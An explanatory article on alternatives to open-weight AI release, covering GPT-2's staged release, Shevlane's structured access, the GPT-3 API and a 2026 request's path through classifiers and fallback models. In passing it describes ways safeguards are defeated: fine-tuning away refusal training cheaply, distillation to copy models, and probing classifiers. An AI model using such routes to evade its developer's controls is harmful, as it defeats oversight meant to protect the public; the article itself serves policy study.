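# Staged Release and Structured Access as Alternatives to Open Weights

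## What lies between a closed model and open weights?

The developer of an artificial intelligence model can keep it private, publish the trained model as a file that anyone can download, or choose an arrangement in between. The best-known arrangements in between are staged release and structured access. In a staged release, the developer makes a model, or a series of models, available in steps, with time between them to study the effects. Under structured access, the developer controls how people interact with the model, which limits how they can use, modify or reproduce it. OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. By 2026 it was checking identity documents before unlocking some of its models' cybersecurity abilities.

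### What weights are

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. Developers train the network by showing it huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has a copy of that list and the software to run it has the model.

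Running a model, also called inference, means passing an input through the network to get an output, without changing the weights. The largest models need expensive hardware to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the weights take up 405 gigabytes of memory. The paper estimates that running the model requires at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of a server to put them in. Much smaller models can run on a personal computer.

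Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training. Developers outside the original company fine-tune models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes.

The same technique can remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and that training is stored in the weights. They also run filters on their own servers and close the accounts of people who abuse the model. Someone who downloads the weights avoids the filters and account checks, and can then train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

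### Why nobody can take weights back

An API (application programming interface) lets a user's software send requests to a model and receive the answers while the model stays on the provider's servers. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider keeps the controls that Toh and Jain list: it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model.

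Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model, in June 2026. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the model became unavailable to customers, and the company later restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government approved. A developer cannot withdraw or restore a model this way once others hold copies of the weights.

When OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse. Takedowns don't remove copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere.

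Monitoring is slightly less clear-cut because some people run downloadable models through commercial hosting companies, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Those companies know which models they are serving, so a developer might arrange some oversight with them. That oversight would not cover anyone who runs a copy on their own machine.

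*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public, because a developer can still open a closed model later but cannot undo the release of its weights.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", although people often use the two interchangeably. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into data, code and weights, and a developer can publish any of these without the others. Meta's Llama models come with weights and the code to run them, but without the training code and under a restrictive licence. They are open-weight, but Bengio and colleagues report that people typically do not count them as open source.

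### Two lists of the options

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, proposed the standard alternative to a plain choice between open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them in six levels:

1. Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and sometimes nobody outside one team. Google's image generator Imagen was an example.
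2. Gradual or staged. The developer releases the system over a period and uses the intervals for research and monitoring, as OpenAI did with four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months.
3. Hosted. People use the model through a website or an app, and can do little beyond typing a request and reading or viewing the result. The image generator Midjourney worked this way through the chat service Discord.
4. Cloud-based or API. Outside software can query the model, and the provider may add functions such as fine-tuning. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 like this.
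5. Downloadable. Users get the weights, but the developer holds back other components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open. Everything is available for download, as with GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI.

Towards the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly, and the developer finds its risks harder to control.

Bengio and colleagues give a later list with seven options. The table sets it beside the nearest of the six levels above.

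| Option in Bengio and colleagues | What users can do | Example | Nearest level in Solaiman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Fully closed |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 | Hosted |
| API access to the model | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | API |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model to their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | API |
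| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Downloadable |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download and run everything, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | Fully open |
| Fully open | Download, change and share everything without restriction | GPT-J, by Solaiman's classification | Fully open |

The lists mostly agree, but they differ on BLOOM, a multilingual model from the volunteer research community BigScience. Solaiman treats it as fully open. Bengio and colleagues place it one step below fully open because its licence forbids certain uses.

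The other difference is that staged release has no row of its own in the later list. That seems right, because staging is a timetable that a developer can apply to any of the other options. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 might count as downloadable by 2023, although it began as a staged release. She also treats the choice between selected users and the general public separately, since a developer can restrict a hosted model, an API or a download. A single line from closed to open therefore combines decisions about how people can access a model, who gets access and when.

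### Who, how deep and when

Kapoor and colleagues separate these decisions by asking, for each component of a model, who can have it and for what purposes. They add that the degree of access may change over time. Arrangements between closed and open therefore vary along three dimensions.

**Who gets access.** A developer may admit everybody, paying customers, professionals who have proved their identity, or a few named partners. Limits on what people may use the model for usually belong in this category too, because the developer admits people for a stated use.

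Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, a person sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers all the internals and includes the ability to fine-tune the model.

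Black-box access can also vary in depth, since a developer can switch off filters or refusals for some users. Some tools for examining a model's internals can work through an API, so a developer can give users deep access without giving them the weights.

A developer may grant access before launch, at launch or long afterwards, either for a few days or permanently. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators' time with an unreleased model can range from less than a week to more than 20 business days.

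Developers can change the timing, audience or depth of access without changing all three. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic launched two models on the same day in June 2026, with the depth of access determined by the audience. The general public got Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), Meta gave out the weights of its language model LLaMA in 2023, which is the deepest form of access, but only to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case.

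The other arrangements also differ mainly in what the developer restricts. In a limited preview, the developer gives a new model only to chosen testers or partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so they could secure their software.

Tiered access gives different users different capabilities or safeguards. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for example, individual applicants must show government identification and pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a banking practice for verifying identity and standing, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. From September 2026, members who failed to meet a new account-security requirement would drop back to ordinary access.

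A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. It could let researchers run in-depth tests on a model without either side revealing its secrets. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

In a delayed open release, a developer publishes a model's weights after a period of closed or structured access. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers who plan to publish weights begin with such a period and publish only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time.

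| Arrangement | Who | How deep | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Often everyone by the last step | Any depth; may grow at each step | In steps, with time for study between them | GPT-2, 2019 |
| Limited preview | Chosen testers or partners | Usually queries only | Before any general launch | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
| Tiered access | Everyone at a basic level, verified users above it | Fewer blocked requests at higher tiers | Once the user passes the checks | Trusted Access for Cyber, 2026 |
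| Gated download | Approved applicants, or those who accept set terms | A full copy of the weights | On approval | LLaMA, 2023 |
| Researcher access | Outside evaluators and academics | Black-box to white-box | Often a short window before launch | Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, 2025 |
| Secure enclave | Approved researchers | Potentially white-box, without a copy | For the length of a study | Proposals for outside evaluators |
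| Delayed open release | Everyone, in the end | A full copy of the weights | After a closed period | Stable Diffusion, 2022 |

The rows overlap. A delayed open release is a staged release that ends with publishing the weights, and a limited preview can be the first stage of almost any kind of release. Gated downloads and delayed open releases both give other people copies of the weights, as GPT-2's staged release did, and no developer can take those copies back.

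### Control retained, benefit preserved

Arrangements this different can be compared by what users gain and what the developer loses. These two tests follow from the five properties that Kapoor and colleagues say set open-weight models apart. Users gain broader access, greater freedom to customise, and the ability to run and adapt the model on their own hardware. The developer loses the power to rescind access and the power to monitor or moderate use.

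A developer's control over a released model depends on whether it can still limit, observe and revoke use. Some arrangements allow only one of these. With a gated download, for example, the developer can limit who gets the weights but has no built-in way to monitor how recipients use them or take them back.

How much of the benefit of open weights a release preserves depends on whether people outside the company can study the model, adapt it, run it and build on it. A release may allow some of these uses but not others. For example, a customer who can fine-tune a model through an API can adapt it and build a product on it, but cannot run it independently of the provider.

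Some of the tension between the tests is inherent. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts among the benefits of open weights that users can host a model privately, without sending data to the provider, and that no provider can change or retire the model they use. Users can't have that privacy if the developer can observe all use, or that permanence if it can withdraw the model. But a researcher can study a model's internals on the developer's servers and may learn much of what a copy would have revealed, while the developer keeps the ability to end the session.

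For both tests, the answer in principle can differ from the answer in practice. Kapoor and colleagues write that developers of closed models can restrict or block malicious users "in theory", which leaves open how often developers notice such users. As for benefits, the licence may allow anyone to run Llama 3.1 405B, but a university department without $200,000 for chips has to rent the hardware or use somebody else's API.

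## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, sometimes in prose close to human writing. OpenAI made four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (weights). The first announcement gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions. The larger versions wrote more coherently. OpenAI published the smallest straight away and the other three over the next nine months.

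### February: 124 million parameters

*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. OpenAI held back the three larger models, the training code and the dataset. The announcement did not yet describe a series of stages. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

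Toby Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and other researchers, shows that OpenAI had mixed motives for the staged release. One senior employee remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport and realising how good the model had become. He also called the decision symbolic. OpenAI expected riskier models within a few years and wanted the field to get used to holding things back before then. So the company was testing both how dangerous GPT-2 was and whether other researchers would go along with a delay.

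OpenAI meant the small model's release to show how people would use and misuse this kind of system. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the episode, reports that they found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted it.

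Many researchers disliked the decision. A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) summed up the academic reaction in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* as the view that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to make it sound special. Some complained that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. Six months later, MIT Technology Review was still reporting the accusation that the decision was a publicity stunt, along with OpenAI's answer that it was an important experiment in handling high-stakes research.

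That dispute is hard to settle. Shevlane points out that a lab can hardly warn that its model has a dangerous new ability without also claiming to be ahead of everyone else. A lab that wants to set an example also needs people to notice it, even if attention is not its motive.

Howard himself took the decision more seriously. He estimated that copying the largest model would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding it would therefore give people at least a couple of months to prepare, which he thought worthwhile. But he ended up undecided, because small organisations would be left without the model, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay to copy it.

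### May: 355 million parameters

In May, OpenAI published the second model and introduced the term "staged release". OpenAI judged it riskier than the first model but much less risky than the largest. OpenAI also believed that many others could already train a similar model, and this reason to publish did not depend on the results of the first stage.

OpenAI released a large set of sample texts from all four versions along with the model, so outsiders could study the unreleased models' output without running them. OpenAI used such samples to test a simple classifier, a program that guesses whether a machine wrote a text from the words and word pairs it contains. Half the test texts were written by humans, so random guessing would score 50%. Solaiman and colleagues report 88% accuracy on the smallest model's text and 74% on the largest's. When the models chose each word from only the 40 most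 likely candidates, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. Detection therefore got harder as the models got larger, and it also depended on a setting that anyone running the model can change.

OpenAI began sharing the two unreleased models with selected outsiders as well. By August it had four partners:

- Cornell University studied whether people fall for machine-written disinformation.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use GPT-2.
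- The University of Oregon examined bias in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions.

OpenAI gave partners a secure interface for generating text, a copy of the model under a legal agreement, or both. The agreement allowed only approved, non-commercial research and barred partners from passing the model on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, although OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partners' liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that these agreements took extensive negotiation and that every extra partner made a leak more likely.

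Most researchers got no such access, and some built their own models in response. Rowan Zellers, at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model. The group would not get the weights and could not change how the model picked its words, which they needed to do for their research. So in under two months they built Grover, a similar model trained to write fake news, and announced it in late May. Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

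Like OpenAI with GPT-2, the Grover team published the smaller generators and kept back the largest. But it also published the training code, which OpenAI had not done, and sent the largest model to researchers who asked by email. Zellers vetted them by searching for their names online. He thought keeping models from researchers was the greater danger, because a model that writes fake news can also be trained to detect it. The largest Grover detected text from the Grover family with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues replied that such defences are imperfect and that publishing a model also helps people who want to misuse it.

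In June a student nearly cut the staged release short. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had trained his own full-size GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Leahy told Shevlane that the project had taken him about 200 hours and roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which Google had given him free.

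OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, called Leahy to explain the disinformation risks and only partly persuaded him. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that researchers should get into the habit of respecting each other's caution before dangerous systems arrived. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private. His model also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

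### August: 774 million parameters

By August, OpenAI had results from its partners. It reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation operation. Detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90% range, but OpenAI thought a useful one might need 99.9% or more, since it would have to catch a good share of machine-written text with very few false alarms.

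OpenAI wrote that the findings on readers made it more cautious about releasing language models. It published the 774-million-parameter version anyway, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of this model could still change the plan for the last version. This left unclear what result would have stopped a release.

OpenAI spoke to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs withheld larger models. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and, according to Shevlane, published the code but kept the weights private.

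Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University published a full-size replica. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate, and that they wanted others to be able to build on theirs. On standard tests, the replica generally scored between OpenAI's two largest versions. The students had used $500,000 worth of free Google computing, but they told Shevlane that most of it went on experiments. One of them thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000.

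Google's generosity was partly commercial. Leahy, the Grover team and the Brown students all trained their models on its cloud service, and one of the Brown students said the company wanted to show off its own AI chips.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users specify the style of its text, including that of a conspiracy forum. Salesforce's researchers argued that open release made their science reproducible and gave defenders the tools they needed. The Grover team then published its largest model too, because others were already available.

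The complaint about reproducibility had some merit. OpenAI had described its training data without publishing the full set, so the Brown students assembled a substitute, OpenWebText. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). OpenAI's partnerships and sample texts met some of researchers' needs but could not replace a dataset that anyone could use to train and compare new models.

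### November: 1.5 billion parameters

Before the last stage, OpenAI wanted to know how much more harm the largest model could do. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch ran a new survey in which no one picked out the best samples. They took 300 stories from each of the three larger models and automatically removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score out of 10.

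| Model | Mean credibility score | OpenAI published it in |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | May 2019 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 | August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 | November 2019 |

The difference between the top two models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small gain as a reason to publish. The survey was narrow, though. The models generated every story from the first sentence of one news article, about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and nobody read a human-written version for comparison. The average also understates the largest model's advantage, since 19 readers gave its stories full marks, against 14 for the next largest. That difference matters if a propagandist can generate a hundred stories and use the best one.

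The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four extremist ideologies and generated about 50 samples from each resulting model. The models quickly learned their sources' vocabulary, and their output mostly matched the intended ideology. In a small test, Grover's detector did much worse on this text than on ordinary GPT-2 output. The study showed that extremists could adapt the model, but it did not measure whether the generated text would persuade anyone.

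OpenAI also built a better detector from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than generate it. The detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues found that it beat detectors made from GPT-2 models of equivalent capacity, which weakened Zellers's argument that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. OpenAI still considered 95% too low for a detector working alone.

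OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases. It published the final model on 5 November. Larger models were already available by then, and the company said it had kept to its schedule to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. An employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the model.

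### When does a stage yield information?

Publishing a small model first is a useful test of a larger one if the small model's risks predict the large one's, if the developer can see misuse when it happens, and if nobody else publishes an equivalent in the meantime. GPT-2's release only partly met each condition.

Results from the smaller models did not reliably predict results for the larger ones. Solaiman and colleagues reported that a RoBERTa detector OpenAI trained on the smallest model's text was 99.3% accurate on that model's text but only 79.3% accurate on the largest model's. Training on the largest model's own text raised accuracy on that model to 96%. The credibility of the generated text also rose unevenly, with a clear jump from the second model to the third and very little after that, so no one could have known from the first two releases where the gains would level off.

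Cornell researchers surveyed readers of the largest model's text, and OpenAI ran its detectors on all four model sizes, so OpenAI did not have to extrapolate from the smaller models. Most of the best evidence therefore came from private testing and sharing, which OpenAI could have done without publishing any weights.

The public stages of GPT-2's release showed what people would build with it. Developers used the early models for code completion, grammar correction and writing tools, which gave OpenAI some confidence about the benefits of the larger ones. Public use can also reveal things that nobody thought to study. In 2021 OpenAI staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that staff had worried about surveillance and had given less thought to people using CLIP to steer image generators, which soon became popular.

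OpenAI had no record of what people did with downloaded copies of GPT-2, so it relied on public forums to look for misuse. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, doubted that this could reveal private plans or the work of advanced groups such as state-backed hackers. Solaiman and colleagues conceded much of this, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The forums were still a reasonable place to look for the less skilled people whom OpenAI expected a release to affect most. A government could have trained its own model without waiting for a release. The monitoring provided decent evidence that amateurs had not rushed to misuse GPT-2, but showed almost nothing about anyone else.

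Clark later became warier of acting on forecasts of harm. Simon Willison (2024) quotes him warning against using imagined future risks to justify current policy, although Clark still supported the original announcement's call for governments to monitor AI more systematically.

The third condition held for about six months. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed public availability of a comparable model by four to seven months. Large companies were more likely to cooperate, he argues, because they could review papers before publication and had policy and public relations staff who worried about the consequences. Universities had little power to stop a student. OpenAI also made its own position harder, since the Grover team and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2 and built replacements when they couldn't get adequate access.

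This condition becomes harder to meet over time, even if everyone cooperates. By May 2024, training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch took 90 minutes and $20, according to Willison (2024).

Controlling model size is also "a very imprecise method" of limiting risk, according to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). A smaller GPT-2 was worse at generating fake news but also at nearly everything else, so its benefits shrank along with its risks. Users could still fine-tune whichever size they had as they liked. Shevlane therefore classes the GPT-2 release as selective disclosure of information, not structured access.

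OpenAI published the weights of its 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss models together in August 2025, rather than staging them by size. It is unclear whether any other developer still stages releases this way. Release dates alone can't settle the question, because a company may publish a small model first only because the large one isn't finished. The Effective Altruism Forum post *staged release* uses the term differently, applying it to closed models and suggesting that developers first offer them without fine-tuning, or give fuller access only to trusted users.

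## How does structured access work, and how did the idea develop?

Once OpenAI had published a version of GPT-2, it could no longer control how people used it. In his 2022 chapter *Structured Access*, Shevlane proposed that developers let people use their models without giving out copies. His main example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI had already offered this way.

### Lending the tool without the file

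Shevlane argues that a trained model is both information and a tool. The information is a file of weights that people can inspect, copy and pass on. When run on a suitable computer, the same file can finish an essay or sort social media posts into political categories. A developer that publishes the file gives people both the information and the tool. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers and answers requests, people can use the tool without learning enough to rebuild it.

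He compares this with laboratories that print DNA to order. The DNA is useful for research, but a customer could in theory use it to make a bioweapon, so the laboratory has to screen its orders. As DNA printers become more common, some biologists want manufacturers to build locks into the machines.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. The first set, use controls, governs who can use the system, for what purpose and with which of its abilities. These controls can be in the software or in the procedure for getting access. A developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software control, or vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis, which is a procedural one. Google used both kinds in its Vision API, limiting face recognition to a particular set of celebrities and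 restricting who could use the feature.

The other set of controls stops people from modifying the model or building their own version of it. Without these, the use controls are easy to get around. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer left out, and someone who also has the code and data can repeat the training without the safety measures. Vetting fails too, because anyone who rebuilds the model can share it with people the developer rejected. Protecting a model from tampering also does little good if the developer will run any request.

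Shevlane contrasts structured access with selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes some information and withholds the rest. Selective disclosure works for facts, since a government can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other details secret. It works badly for dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, because the same know-how serves both. Users know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it however they like.

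Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive or biased, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users found substitute code online and could then generate replies, including offensive ones. Shevlane concedes that people who go to this trouble may be more responsible on average, but it is a crude way to select them.

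Published information is also hard to contain and impossible to recall. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the theory, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can reverse a technology's effects by the time they are clear.

Developers can provide structured access without keeping everything about a model secret. Shevlane wants them to release information that is valuable to the public but of little help to anyone trying to copy the model.

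### Local copies and cloud services

In principle, a developer can apply structured access to software that runs on the user's own machine. Some software has to run locally, such as a self-driving car's, because the car may not always have an internet connection. The developer can add a second model that filters the first one's output, distribute copies only to chosen users, or require a licence key that expires.

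Making the copy resistant to tampering is harder. Shevlane describes several experimental methods:

- The developer trains a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and distributes that one, which hides the original's structure and is less suited to fine-tuning.
- The developer adds extra weights that leave performance unchanged until someone alters them, at which point the model stops working properly.
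- The developer trains the model to work well only with a secret key, which secure hardware can hold.

He calls local deployment an uphill struggle, and a determined attacker may still recover the model.

With a cloud service, the developer can write and enforce rules for using the model, so it doesn't have to build every distinction between good and bad uses into the software. It can also offer some of the freedoms of open weights without releasing the weights. A customer could propose a modification for the developer to vet and carry out. A researcher could submit a program that examines the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results.

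The separation between tool and information is still imperfect, because every answer is information. A customer who collects enough answers can use them to train a new model, a technique called distillation. Shevlane suggests query quotas as one defence.

Many university laboratories also can't afford to run a cloud service. He proposes a shared hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. This would partly answer the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies.

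### The GPT-3 API

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta, a trial for which people had to request access. It gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would help pay for its research, the models were so large that only bigger companies could have run them, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily through an API. Only the last reason is about safety, so the API is weak evidence that a company would choose structured access even when doing so loses money.

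Developers could experiment once OpenAI admitted them, but they had to pass another review before offering an application to the public. On the review form, OpenAI asked for a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and plans for growth, according to Packt's *Completing the pre-launch review request*, a chapter from a guide to GPT-3. Reviewers considered who would use the application, how risky it was and how the developer would deal with misuse.

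OpenAI also looked at how open-ended an application was. An application that lets people generate large amounts of any text they like is easier to abuse than one with a narrow purpose. Shevlane reports that OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. It did not want developers to build a chatbot that would discuss anything, but its documentation suggested that one limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable.

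A developer could build the mathematics chatbot without retraining GPT-3. The application would put each user's question after a few sample exchanges, including one in which the chatbot declined to answer a question about the 1996 US presidential election. GPT-3 would tend to continue the pattern. Because these prompts passed through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could in theory notice if the developer later removed the restriction.

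By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, together generating about 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that the company reviewed every application and required safeguards such as rate limits, checks on users or a person to supervise the output. OpenAI also had a filter that classed text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. It set the filter cautiously and accepted that more harmless text would be flagged.

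OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021, so people in supported countries could sign up and start immediately. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards made this possible, including models that followed instructions more reliably. It still reviewed applications before launch, and it prohibited some content, such as adult material, because its systems could not reliably separate acceptable uses from harmful ones.

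Through the API, OpenAI also learned about misuse that it could not have discovered by monitoring forums for discussion of GPT-2. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors who had tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It gives no estimate of how many others went undetected. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output to hinder people writing fake articles, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

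OpenAI ended advance review in two steps. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025), from October 2022 developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval, and from November they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. In a notice quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company explained that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble at the start. Volume probably mattered too, since staff can read 300 applications but would have struggled to read those of the tens of thousands of developers building on the API.

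### One request in 2026

A request to a model can now pass through many controls, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its update, Fable 5.1. Suppose a security engineer wants Fable to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, to test their company's systems.

Access depends first on the engineer's account, which determines whether the engineer can use only Fable or also Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Each model has its own rate limits, and even refused requests count towards them. *Handle streaming refusals* explains that Anthropic's servers also reject faulty requests with an error code.

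Anthropic then checks for policy violations using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs. They examine everything Fable reads for the task, including files, web search results and saved memory, so a document the engineer attached could trigger a block even if the typed question was harmless.

The classifiers cover offensive hacking, much of biology, attempts at distillation and some work on building advanced language models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The engineer's request would probably fail, because building exploits is restricted and the classifiers block even security work that might be defensive.

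If the classifiers let the request through, Fable starts to answer. Fable may still decline because of its training, and that refusal arrives as ordinary text. The classifiers also check the output as Fable produces it and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the unfinished text.

A blocked request may then go to a weaker model. In the Claude apps this happens automatically unless the user has turned it off. As of autumn 2026, hacking requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The engineer would see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Opus has its own safeguards, so it might also refuse. Some of Fable's guardrails were not visible at first, and Anthropic made them visible in June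 2026 after an apology, according to WinBuzzer (2026).

In software that uses the API, rerouting happens only if the developer switches it on. The developer can accept the fallback model Anthropic recommends or choose up to three themselves. After a fallback, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model took over, so later requests in the conversation can go straight to it. A refusal by Fable itself, rather than by a classifier, does not trigger a fallback.

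Under a policy it announced in June 2026, Anthropic stores all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, whether or not it blocks the request. This includes traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic says it won't train models on the data and will log every time an employee looks at it. The records help it find attacks spread over many requests, each of which might look harmless alone.

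Enforcement can therefore come after the conversation ends. Anthropic analyses past use for patterns of misuse and retrains its classifiers when people find ways round them. It also charges for some blocked requests, including biology requests, to discourage large-scale probing of its safeguards. The charges apply only where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes, so hacking requests that a classifier blocks before Fable answers are free. The engineer can report a wrong decision or apply to a verification programme for fewer restrictions on security work. Under OpenAI's policies, people who break the rules may lose access, and they can appeal.

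Most of these steps are use controls in Shevlane's sense. The distillation classifier is a control on reproduction, and so is the classifier that blocks attempts to make Fable write out its internal reasoning, which a rival could use as training data. The classifier for language model development has a more openly commercial purpose. Anthropic says it covers requests that could help people build competing models, which its terms restrict. OpenAI also limits training substitutes for its models by contract, and it clarified those limits in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). The same controls can prevent misuse and keep out competitors, and users can't always tell which purpose a given block serves.

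### From model size to particular abilities

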